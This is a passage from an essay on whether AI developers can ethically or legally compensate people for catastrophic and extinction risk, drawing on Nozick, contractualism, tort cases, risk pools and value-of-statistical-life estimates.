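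AI developers have little coverage for a catastrophe. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, which is 1.5 percent of the $20 billion that Trout treats as the limit of commercial insurance. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the same filing, it said its insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

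Legislators have not filled the gap. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although a revised EU law on defective products now covers software. In September 2026, CSIS urged Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for the private market, modeled on those for nuclear accidents and terrorism, but cautioned that the nuclear version would need major changes. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, while a single faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

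Those businesses might also be in many countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a patient may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would owe anything. An American liability pool would help that patient only if its rules allowed claims from abroad.

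## The case that no payment could make the risk acceptable

Under insurance, liability pools and advance payments, a developer may expose people to danger from AI if it pays the right price. People who think no payment could make the risk acceptable argue that developers need permission from those they endanger, and that paying people who can't refuse is no substitute.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares a developer to a taxi driver approaching a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the passengers whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would say no, but at least the driver asked. Häggström notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked very few, perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

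Suppose the driver instead throws $200,000 into the back seat and accelerates. A passenger who would have agreed for $100,000 is better off by their own standards, but can still object that the driver had no right to force the sale. A larger payment wouldn't answer that objection, because the passenger still wouldn't have had a choice.

### Why compensation is not consent

Lawyers distinguish two ways of protecting what belongs to someone. Under a property rule, nobody may take it without the owner's consent, however much they offer. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it without asking if they pay for the loss. Governments use a liability rule when they take land for a road and pay the owner its value. If people couldn't decline Soares's payments, only a liability rule would protect their lives.

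According to Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, compensation "serves to right what would otherwise count as wrongful injuries." Madeleine Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, answers with the example of a stolen bicycle. The thief has caused a loss and has also violated the owner's right to the bicycle. A new bicycle makes up for the loss, as it would if the old one had fallen into a river, but it does not address the violation. Gerald Gaus takes a similar view in an essay that Chapman (1991) summarizes in *Compensatory Justice*. He argues that aggressors can repay the harm they did, but that no transfer of resources can right a wrong.

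Hayenhjelm argues that even if a developer paid people enough that they didn't mind the risk, not minding would fall short of consenting. A voter who has read only one candidate's program might prefer that candidate, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to cast the vote. Similarly, an economist might estimate from wages that a person would bear a certain risk for $1,000, while the person wants to learn more about AI before deciding. Acting on the estimate would take away the person's choice of when they know enough to decide.

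Hayenhjelm does think payment can sometimes right a wrong, if it expresses real regret and an intention not to repeat the wrong. A developer paying in advance can't meet that condition, because it is about to do what it is paying for. If it pays every year and then trains another model, it resembles a bully who compensates the victim after each attack and treats the money as the cost of continuing.

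People often protest when a company offers money for environmental damage it plans to do, yet consider it a serious injustice when a company fails to pay for damage it has already done. O'Neill (2017) argues that these reactions are consistent, because a court can award damages without assuming that money measures what people lost.

### Nozick's limits on paying to cross a boundary

Robert Nozick set limits on his own rule that people may infringe rights if they pay enough. In "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk," a chapter of his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he pictures rights as a boundary around each person and asks why a society shouldn't let others cross it if they fully compensate the person inside.

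One of his answers concerns the gains from exchange. Suppose a developer would pay up to $300 for each person's permission, and each person would accept $100. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, and they might bargain their way to any price in that range. A rule that requires only full compensation fixes the price at $100. Because the developer doesn't need permission under this rule, it keeps the other $200 per person, or $1.6 trillion across eight billion people.

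Soares's scheme may barely compensate people, since he requires only that each person prefer having the money and the risk to having neither. Nozick's objection is strong against such a payment but weaker against a generous one. A regulator could raise the payment to $200, but that would be a guess at the price people would have negotiated, and Nozick thought letting them negotiate was the best way to find the right price.

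Nozick's other main answer is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbor slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbor lucky. But if a stranger told that same person, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," they would spend the month afraid. People don't react this way to every loss. Nozick would not spend a month in fear knowing that someone might take his car and fully compensate him. When people do fear a harm, compensating only the victims leaves out everyone who was afraid but never attacked.

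This is a better objection to liability pools than to advance payment. The people who lived near Duke Power's reactors would have received nothing from the pool for their fear, whereas a payment to everyone at risk could include something for it. Nozick replies that almost no one could afford to compensate everyone who felt afraid. Fear is also an unreliable guide to what people are owed, because a company could reduce it by hiding the danger. Nozick asks whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquilizers instead of money.

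Nozick also thought that some injuries can't be compensated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives killing, maiming and lifelong enslavement as examples. A liability rule that allowed killing with full compensation would in practice forbid it, because nobody could pay that compensation, so the rule would protect people's lives as firmly as a property rule.

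Nozick is less strict about risks of death. He suggests that if money can't make up for a death, the next best arrangement might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk, which is close to what Soares proposes. He also describes a way to turn a promise of later payment into money now. If a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed and their estate would be owed $10 million, they could sell the right to that payment to a company for up to $1,000, but a right to payment in the event of extinction would be worthless.

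Nozick would allow someone to cross a boundary without consent, and pay afterward, only when asking first would be impossible or very costly and the act doesn't cause fear. Asking eight billion people would be costly, so AI developers might meet the first condition. But they fail the second if many people fear what they are building. Nozick admits he never found a precise principle that combined these considerations.

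The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Nozick's chapter on risk and compensation fits awkwardly with the rest of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he says that people may not be used for others' ends without their consent. Payment can make up for someone's loss of welfare, but they have still been used without their consent.

### What developers would be owed if their work were banned

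Nozick has a separate "principle of compensation": when society forbids people to do something only because it might cause harm, those the ban protects should compensate those it disadvantages. An epileptic could drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. If others ban that person from driving for their own safety, Nozick thinks they should pay for the disadvantage, for example by covering the cost of taxis.

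Nozick does not think society owes anything to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on others, or to a manufacturer it stops from using an unusually dangerous process. The manufacturer has lost only its most profitable option, whereas a person who can't drive is worse off than normal because almost everyone drives. If a ban on advanced AI cost a developer $100 billion in expected profits but left it able to earn $10 billion from safer products, his principle would apparently give it nothing for the $90 billion difference.

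Whether people barred from an activity are owed compensation depends on how one describes the activity. Training a frontier model is rare and dangerous, but it is also a way of earning a living, which almost everyone does. Nozick concedes that if the dangerous process were someone's only way to earn a living, that person should perhaps be compensated. Few AI engineers are in that position. A small business that lost ordinary software to a broadly written ban would have a better claim.

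*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban that could last for decades, and acknowledges that it would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Patients who would have received new medicines might lose far more than shareholders. But Nozick's principle requires compensation only for people who are forbidden to act, not for those who would have benefited from the action.

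Nozick's critics argue that if the public has a right to stop a dangerous activity, it owes nothing for stopping it, and if it has no such right, it should leave the activity alone. Nozick replies that people may have a right to stop an activity only if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. For AI, this compensation would probably cost little.

### Losses that payments to the living leave out

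Even if everyone alive accepted a payment, most of the people affected might not have been born yet. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, or 1.25 million for each person alive today. By that estimate, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, like the one in Weil's example, would be 10 billion future lives as well as 8,000 present ones.

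Money that a developer put in trust for future people would not compensate anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect it. If humanity survived, the money would go to people whom the gamble had not harmed.

It is also unclear whether someone who never exists has lost anything. In Chapman's collection, James Fishkin describes two ways to think about the interests of possible people. One ties each claim to a particular person, but then the people harmed and the people compensated may not be the same. The other is based on how well off future people will be, whoever they are. That makes it easier to count extinction as an enormous loss, but it treats people as interchangeable and doesn't identify anyone to pay.

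Häggström now considers future generations an impractical detour in arguing for action on AI, because AI may threaten people alive today within a few years. That seems right if the aim is to persuade people. But anyone who gives much weight to future lives has to accept that people alive today could accept payment for only a tiny part of what developers are risking.

Living people also care about things that would end with humanity, such as a language, a religion or a scientific project that takes centuries. *The Irreplaceability of Place* discusses a smaller loss of this kind, the loss of a homeland, which residents of small island states face. Goodin distinguishes compensation that gives people new means to the same ends from compensation that helps them pursue other ends. The article argues that neither works for a homeland, because a homeland's value is historical, personal and sacred,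 and that offering people other ends can sometimes contribute to the harm.

Someone who has spent their life teaching an endangered language could use a developer's payment to travel or buy a house. The money might also help the language survive for now. But it couldn't replace the future speakers the teacher was doing the work for.

### Goods without a monetary equivalent

Some philosophers hold that certain goods have no equivalent in money. Suppose a person can't say whether a close friendship is worth more or less than $1 million. If the two were equal, adding a dollar would make the money worth more than the friendship, and hardly anyone thinks it would. The friendship may therefore be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the money. If so, nobody can calculate the sum that would fully compensate for losing it.

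Some people may refuse any sum for the loss of their children or of humanity, which would mean their willingness to accept (WTA) that loss has no upper limit. But people often accept money for a small chance of losing something irreplaceable. A parent who would never sell a child, for example, may take a better-paid job that means driving the child farther to school every day.

This is the most serious weakness in the claim that no payment could ever be enough. But it doesn't justify forcing a payment on people, because the parent chose the job and could have turned it down.

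### Flying, power stations and the size of the risk

Häggström would not object to a taxi driver's maneuver that had a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of killing everyone in the car, and would hardly worry about an AI model with the same chance of ending civilization. At those odds, the expected loss would be almost zero even with 10 quadrillion future lives at stake. Irreplaceable goods would be about as safe as before, and few people would be afraid.

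A smaller risk doesn't weaken the demand for consent in the same way, because the developer still hasn't asked the people who would bear it. The unfair division of gains could also remain when the risk is small, because it depends on the developer's profit.

Taken literally, the demand for consent would therefore forbid flying and power stations, which is the problem of paralysis again. According to *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), that problem appears fatal to a right against risk unless someone can justify a threshold. Weakening the demand doesn't easily solve the problem, because the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks that anything less than a veto for each person shouldn't be called informed consent. But if everyone had a veto, one holdout could demand nearly all of a project's profit.

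Nozick discusses a partial answer from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who suggests that people might agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, because each would gain the freedom to drive in return for tolerating other drivers. Nozick notes that even this arrangement is unfair to a child killed by a car, who never gets to drive. The bargain fits advanced AI much less well, because a few companies impose the danger and nobody else gains permission to do anything comparable.

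The size of the risk also matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many experts expect a risk of extinction of around 10 percent, which is far above anything Fried would call normal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a risk of up to 2 percent in exchange for AI's benefits, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't specify his own limit, but it is well below what he considers the current risk. Someone who would permit flying but not the development of superintelligence needs a limit of this kind, so they can't base the case on consent alone.

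### Refusing the money, or putting it to a vote

Refusing payment protects people only if the refusal stops the developer. If the developer goes ahead anyway, someone who turned down $1,000 on principle faces the same danger as a neighbor who took it, and has $1,000 less. People could take the money while denying that it bought their permission. Hayenhjelm allows payment a similarly limited role. When a society has agreed to build a nuclear power station, it can pay the people who live nearby for bearing more than their share of the risk. The payment makes the arrangement fairer but does not justify it.

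Häggström thinks that the individual informed consent doctors seek doesn't suit projects on this scale, but that AI companies still need democratic consent. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he saw neither condition met in 2025.

The Truthdig opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* predicts that voters would probably end the effort to build superintelligence. It cites a 2026 Pew study in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The prediction is plausible but far from certain, because many people who are concerned about a technology would not ban it.

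A vote would need careful design. An American election would include only about 4 percent of the people at risk. Voters would also have to set one limit on the total risk from all AI systems, as Häggström's warning about repeated risks implies. If they approved a 2 percent risk of extinction for each model separately, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th model.

Nozick would reject even a well-designed vote, because he thinks a group can't acquire rights that none of its members had. But most people accept that a majority may approve an airport or a reactor over some residents' objections. Voters could also make payment a condition of their approval, so that the public, not the developer, set the price. Still, if 90 percent of the world's people voted in favor, the other 800 million would face a chance of death that they had refused, and they couldn't move away from it as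 residents can from a reactor.

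## Whether paying for a risk settles what is owed if harm follows

Suppose a developer pays everyone alive $10 for the danger from a new AI model, and the model later causes a disaster that injures a million people. When the injured ask for damages, the developer answers that it has already paid them. Whether that is enough depends partly on what the $10 was for. If exposure to danger is a loss in itself, the money may have covered only that loss. If people lose nothing until something goes wrong, the money looks more like an early and heavily discounted payment for the injuries.

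### Whether exposure is a loss in itself

Philosophers usually approach this question through cases where a risk causes no harm and the person in danger never learns of it. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, and the gun doesn't fire. Nearly everyone agrees that the woman did something wrong, but it is less clear that the housemate is worse off if she never finds out.

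Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that being exposed to a risk is itself a harm, because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks and are worse off when that preference is thwarted. Bowen replies that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid the harm it might bring. Someone who wants an apple on a high branch also wants a ladder, but finding one doesn't make that person better off than someone who can reach the apple from the ground. Similarly, the housemate wanted to avoid the risk in order to stay unhurt, which she did.

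The philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that people put at risk lose some of their freedom to run their own lives. For example, a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it. In a note to *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest does nothing to someone who lives and works in a city. Bowen adds that the sleeping housemate wasn't choosing between any options, and that endangering a baby is just as wrong although a baby has no autonomy to lose. An AI risk that threatened everyone would leave people no safe alternative, but if the risk were small, most of them would probably go on living as before.

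The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that a risk can be a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, explain his argument, which depends on what a probability is. If a probability is only what the evidence supports, an unloaded gun that everyone reasonably believed was loaded would harm the person it was pointed at. If it is how often acts of a certain kind cause injury, the answer depends on how narrowly we define the kind. One in six shots at Russian roulette kills, but if this chamber is empty, no shot with the cylinder in exactly this position does. It would be odd for harm to the person at risk to depend on how much we knew about the cylinder.

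Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, makes a related objection using a machine that fires a gun if it draws ball 13 from a set of 20 numbered balls. Someone who could predict perfectly that a different ball would come up would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that there was no risk in this case. On this account, the real probability is what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning every relevant fact that anyone could know. Like the temperature, that probability doesn't depend on people's opinions and could make someone unsafe. This may defend the idea that risk can be a harm, but no regulator could use the ideal reasoner's figure to set a payment.

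The skeptics seem right about the housemate, whose life goes exactly as it would have anyway. But exposure can justify payment without being a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta argue that wrongly imposing a risk is enough to justify payment. Ferretti, in *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, suggests that pollution worsens people's prospects even when their welfare hasn't fallen, for example by making them more likely to fall ill or see their property lose value. Ferretti would have polluters pay a levy in advance to improve those prospects.

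### How courts treat people who are exposed but not ill

American courts have mostly refused to award damages for exposure alone. In the leading case, *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Michael Buckley, a pipefitter who had spent about an hour of each working day for three years removing insulation that contained asbestos. The railroad admitted negligence, but Buckley was still healthy when he sued. His experts gave two estimates of his added risk of death, 1 to 5 percent and 1 to 3 percent. At $10 million for a statistical life, even a 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000.

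He sought damages for his fear of cancer and the cost of future checkups, not the value of the risk itself. The Court ruled that he could recover nothing for his distress unless he developed symptoms, and it refused to award him a lump sum for the checkups. It worried that judges and juries would struggle to tell serious claims from trivial ones, and that companies would face very many claims and unpredictable liability.

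Six years later the Court allowed a railroad worker who already had asbestosis, a lung disease, to recover damages for his fear of getting cancer as well. The vote was 5–4, according to Kinnaird (2003) in *Fear-of-Cancer Claims After Norfolk & Western Railway v. Ayers*. The worker in the earlier case also feared cancer, but he was not ill.

Under this approach, healthy people receive nothing for the danger, but they can still sue if they later fall ill, as Buckley could. A person who accepted a developer's $10 as full settlement would give up that right.

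The legal scholar Glen Robinson would instead let people sue for an ongoing risk and recover its value. According to Vincent's *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*, Robinson relies partly on cases in which courts compensated patients whose doctors had destroyed their chance of recovery. Robinson considers gaining a chance of something bad equivalent to losing a chance of something good. Vincent disagrees, using the example of someone in a room with four doors, one leading to safety and the others to hungry lions. Locking the safe door guarantees that anyone who leaves will meet a lion, whereas unlocking another lion's door only makes that more likely.

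That contrast holds when someone loses their last chance, but most exposures leave some chance of escape. Handfield and Pisciotta point out that raising someone's risk of a fatal cancer from 10 to 15 percent also lowers their chance of avoiding it from 90 to 85 percent. It would be strange if they were owed money under the second description but not the first.

Other legal scholars doubt that the payment has much to do with the exposed person's loss. Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, argues that neither justice nor social welfare supports making people pay merely for exposing others to risk. Rosenberg, in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, defends claims based on risk, but finds that deterrence is their strongest and perhaps only justification. If Rosenberg is right, the main reason to make a developer pay for exposure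 is to encourage it to be careful, so the developer has little reason to say that the payment also covers the injuries.

### Owing for the risk, not the result

A developer could find a better defense in McCarthy's view that people have a right not to be put in danger by others. McCarthy builds on that right a theory of liability in which what people owe depends on the risks they create, not on the injuries they happen to cause. Handfield and Pisciotta defend the theory against legal philosophers' objections.

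One attraction of the theory is that it gives luck a smaller role. In a 1948 California case, two hunters fired carelessly in the direction of the same man and one of them hit him. They behaved equally badly, so it seems arbitrary for only one to owe him anything. (Nobody could prove which hunter had hit him, and the court allowed him to recover from either or both.)

The theory also helps when nobody can trace an injury to its cause. If a factory's pollution raises everyone's cancer risk from 10 to 15 percent, it probably causes a third of the cancers, but no patient can show that the factory caused theirs. A rule based on risk could make the factory pay each patient a third of the damages. A patient with a $300,000 loss would receive $100,000, whereas a court that required proof of the cause might award nothing.

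Handfield and Pisciotta take an example from McCarthy that is closer to the case of extinction. Scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits to compensate her until she develops the cancer, no sum is likely to make up for her approaching death. But before the accident, she might have accepted such a small risk for a modest payment. The scientists can therefore compensate her more easily for the risk than for the cancer.

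If she takes the money and later develops the cancer, the scientists owe her nothing more under McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule, because they owed her for the risk and have paid. McCarthy's alternative, a guarantee to compensate for any harm, is another way of paying the same debt, so she couldn't insist on both. The developer could likewise tell a million injured people that it had already paid them for the risk.

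### Fifty cents now or $500,000 later

The case of Jeb, the Amish farmer who loses an arm to airplane debris, is aimed at this kind of answer. Endörfer discusses it within contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a terrible burden on one. So it would be wrong, for example, to kill someone to spare ten million people a slight discomfort.

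Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. Ex ante contractualists compare people's burdens before anyone knows who will suffer, so they discount each possible injury by how unlikely it is. Ex post contractualists compare burdens as they will stand after the expected injuries have happened, so they count the whole burden on whoever suffers one, even though nobody can yet name that person.

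About ten of the ten million people under Jeb's flight path will be injured, and if the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one injury is above 99.99 percent. An ex ante contractualist treats the risk to each person as a tiny burden, which passengers' interest in flying easily outweighs. An ex post contractualist instead considers the burden on someone who loses an arm, and would prohibit the flights unless that person could receive enough compensation.

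Endörfer puts full compensation for the arm at $500,000. The airlines could promise that sum to everyone injured, or they could multiply it by the one-in-a-million risk, pay each of the ten million people 50 cents, and owe nothing more.

People who cared only about the average result would have no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other, and would give up the promise if the airlines raised the payment to $1. Jeb would then lose his arm and have received only $1. Endörfer considers it callous to tell him that the airlines have settled their debt. Because ex ante contractualists judge the arrangement only by people's prospects before the accident, they can't explain why he should get more.

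### Whether aid, fear or caution could rescue the smaller payment

An ex ante contractualist might say that people have a duty to help Jeb whatever the airlines have paid him. Endörfer answers that if this help were worth as much as $500,000, ex post contractualists could allow flying too, and ex ante contractualists could no longer claim that their view is less restrictive. If the help covered only a bandage and a ride to the hospital, Jeb would still have no prosthesis and no compensation for his lost income, although others could easily provide both.

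The first half of that answer matters more to the two schools of philosophers than to Jeb, who would be happy with generous help. His problem is that a duty to help falls on anyone who can easily do so. After an AI disaster, it would fall mainly on taxpayers, and the developer would have avoided the bill by paying each person $10.

A second reply is that people under the flight path would fear ending up like Jeb, and that only a promise of full compensation would reassure them. Endörfer doubts that a one-in-a-million risk frightens people that much. If it did, the airlines could pay a little more than 50 cents to make up for the fear, and Jeb would still have almost nothing after the accident.

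Most people are also cautious about large losses, and would rather have the promise of $500,000 than 50 cents. But a cautious person would give up the promise for a high enough price, such as Endörfer's example of $10,000. Paying everyone that much would cost $100 billion, while compensating the injured would cost an expected $5 million. Contractualists can't object to the total, because they don't add up small burdens. They could object if each passenger's share were large, but a few dollars would probably satisfy most people.

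Offering both the 50 cents and the $500,000 doesn't help either. Together they are worth $1 on average, so someone who cared only about averages would be just as content with $1 in advance and nothing later.

Insurance matters more than any of these replies. If Jeb could use his 50 cents to buy $500,000 of cover, the two arrangements would be interchangeable, and it would be harder to call the airlines callous for leaving the choice to him. Real insurers charge more than the expected loss, so a fair payment must be somewhat higher. They also refuse to cover some dangers. American household policies exclude nuclear accidents, for example, and insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. Where people can't buy insurance, Endörfer's objection applies in full.

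Endörfer prefers the ex post view. If falling debris killed people instead of maiming them, this view would normally make it wrong to fly over people who gain nothing from the flights, because no payment could make up for their deaths. Endörfer accepts this, and suggests that perhaps airlines shouldn't fly over homes and builders shouldn't start projects on which they expect a worker to die. Many readers will find that too strict, but they can still agree that Jeb deserves more than 50 cents when others could give him more at little cost.

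### A pool that charges for risk and pays for harm

The philosopher Fei Song (2019) proposes separating what the person creating a risk pays from what the victim receives. Under the system in *Regarding a Risk-Pooling System of compensation*, anyone who endangers others pays the expected cost of the harm into a social pool in advance, and anyone who suffers harm draws out roughly its actual cost. The airlines would pay in $5 million, and the ten people injured would receive $500,000 each. Song argues that such a pool would reduce the cost of gathering information, deter carelessness and still encourage useful activities.

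Handfield and Pisciotta had already suggested a similar rule, although under theirs people pay only after someone is hurt. In their example, each of ten drivers has a 5 percent chance of injuring each of the others, and an injury costs $200. Each driver owes $10 for each of the nine people they endanger, or $90, so the group owes $900. On average, the group causes 4.5 injuries, which also cost $900. Equally careful drivers pay the same amount regardless of luck, and the injured receive full compensation.

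Song's pool avoids the callousness objection, because Jeb gets his $500,000. It also charges developers for danger in years when nothing goes wrong, unlike the American nuclear pool's second layer. But developers' contributions can cover the payouts only if the pool includes many separate risks. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a million people at a cost of $500,000 each. The damage would be $500 billion, and the developer would contribute a thousandth of that, or $500 million. If the disaster happened, the developer's money would provide only $500 per victim. To pay the rest, the pool would need large reserves, a government guarantee or contributions from about a thousand similar but unrelated risks.

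Such a pool for extinction risk would collect money every year and never pay any out. The charge might make developers more careful, but the people they endangered would receive nothing.

### What remains to be paid after an AI disaster

If people survive the disaster, Endörfer's objection is a good reply to the developer that paid everyone $10, because the injured are still injured and somebody could still help them. A law that required advance payments should therefore let people accept the money without giving up any later claim. Otherwise a developer could use a small payment to escape a very large debt, and people who needed the $10 would find it hardest to refuse.

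The developer could fairly complain about paying twice for the same harm. Subtracting $10 from each victim's award would do little to fix this, because most of the advance payments would have gone to people who were never hurt. A better solution is to pay in advance only for harm that later compensation would not cover. If Jeb could count on the full $500,000, he would need nothing beforehand for the injury itself. If the airlines could afford only $200,000, he would still risk losing the other $300,000. At odds of one in a million, that risk is worth 30 cents.

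Advance payment matters more when the disaster might kill people, because damages can support a family after a death but the person who died can't receive them. Money paid beforehand can at least go to that person while they are alive. The family should still be able to claim for its own loss.

After an extinction, there would be no later claims to preserve. Leaving Jeb with 50 cents was callous because someone could have given him $500,000. Nobody could do anything comparable for the dead, so a developer that had paid in advance would not be withholding a better remedy.

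The advance payment may still not be enough. The airlines could calculate Jeb's 50 cents by multiplying the $500,000 that would make up for his arm by the probability of his losing it. No sum makes up for a death, so the developer couldn't calculate a payment this way. It would have to find out what people would accept for the risk itself, as the scientists would with the hospital visitor.

Endörfer treats the lack of any remedy as a reason to avoid the danger rather than to pay for it sooner. The prohibition applies when someone will almost certainly suffer the harm, so a small chance that everyone will die together needs separate treatment. It also exempts activities that prevent more deaths than they cause. Ambulances may speed through red lights if that saves more people than it kills, but not to deliver medicine for a cold. A developer could make the same argument for an AI system it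 expected to save more lives than it endangered, but not for one that would only make people richer.

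## What the bill would be at the official value of a statistical life

To pay people for the risk of death itself, a developer would need a price for it. American agencies use one, the value of a statistical life (VSL), to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The developer would owe each person the VSL multiplied by the probability that AI will kill them. Informed people disagree about both numbers, but far more about the probability.

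### Where the official price comes from

Most estimates start with wages. Economists collect data on thousands of workers, including their pay, education, industry and the death rate in their occupation, and estimate how much more people earn in deadlier jobs than in similar but safer ones. An extra 50 cents an hour would come to roughly $1,000 a year for a full-time worker, the amount in the earlier hazard-pay example.

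Other economists use surveys. In an example from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency, researchers ask people what they would pay to lower their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. An average answer of $100 implies a VSL of $10 million. The agency based its official figure on 26 studies, 21 of wages and five of survey answers.

Current official figures are higher than the $10 million used so far. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in 2026, gives $14.2 million. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The EPA still uses $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or roughly $12 million after inflation. At these values, a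 1 percent risk of death would cost a developer about $120,000 to $142,000 per American.

These figures are less up to date than they look. The health department's central estimate began as the midpoint of a range from a review of older studies, and officials have raised it by about 55 percent since 2013 for inflation and income growth. EPA (2024) concedes that the studies behind its own figure may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income."

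Agencies generally apply one VSL to people of every age. The health department also values each year of life at $611,000, which it gets by dividing the $14.1 million VSL by a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy, with later years counting for less. If developers paid by the year, they would owe a 40-year-old $141,000 for a 1 percent risk but someone with five years left only about $28,000. Paying older people less would be hard to defend politically. When the EPA valued the lives of people over 65 at a discount in 2003, there was an outcry, and agencies have avoided such discounts since.

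### Whether dangerous jobs really pay more

The wage method assumes that employers have to pay more for dangerous work. The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes this in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), following the economist Peter Dorman, who argues that there is no good evidence of such a premium. Wages also depend on skill, bargaining power and how unpleasant the work is, and it is easy to mistake their effects for the effect of danger in a statistical comparison.

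In the comments on Gelman's post, one reader cited two newer studies that do find a premium, one on Alaskan fishing crews and one on workplace safety inspections. Dorman replied that the fishing premium might reflect the misery of working in bad weather as well as the danger. Still, Dorman would not be surprised if those crews did earn extra for the danger, because the risks are vivid and capable workers are scarce. On the inspections, Dorman wanted case studies of factories where wages came under downward pressure after an inspection made the work safer.

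Another reader pointed to the large bonuses that Russia pays people to fight in Ukraine. Gelman accepted the example but saw no reason why the payment a soldier accepts for danger should match what a civilian would want for breathing a pollutant. A third reader doubted that children or people who dig cobalt in illegal mines receive any hazard pay.

Some dangerous jobs probably pay a premium, especially where workers understand the risk and can easily go elsewhere. The case for a single figure that fits everyone is much weaker. Workers who don't know about a danger, or can't afford to refuse it, will accept less pay than they otherwise would. People who choose dangerous work probably also mind danger less than most. Both effects would make a VSL based on wages understate the payment the general public would require. Surveys don't depend on anyone's bargaining power, but respondents don't have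 to pay anything.

### Jones's budget for safety

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, applies the VSL to AI, starting from a comparison with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones thinks each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That amount covers their whole remaining life, so society could spread the cost over 20 years, at about 6 percent a year of the country's annual output of $85,000 per head.

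Whether society should spend that much depends on how well the spending works. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones cautiously puts it at 0.01. The risk is 1 percent. The value of life is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year, or about 180:

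0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So even if spending does very little good, it is probably worth devoting about 1.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) to safety.

In Jones's full model, safety spending is more effective. The baseline is a 1 percent risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Safety work can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. At that level of spending, the effectiveness is about 0.27, which is 27 times the cautious guess. That gap explains most of the difference between the two results.

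The table shows how the answer moves when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations count for something | 29.5% |

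Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including risks between zero and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

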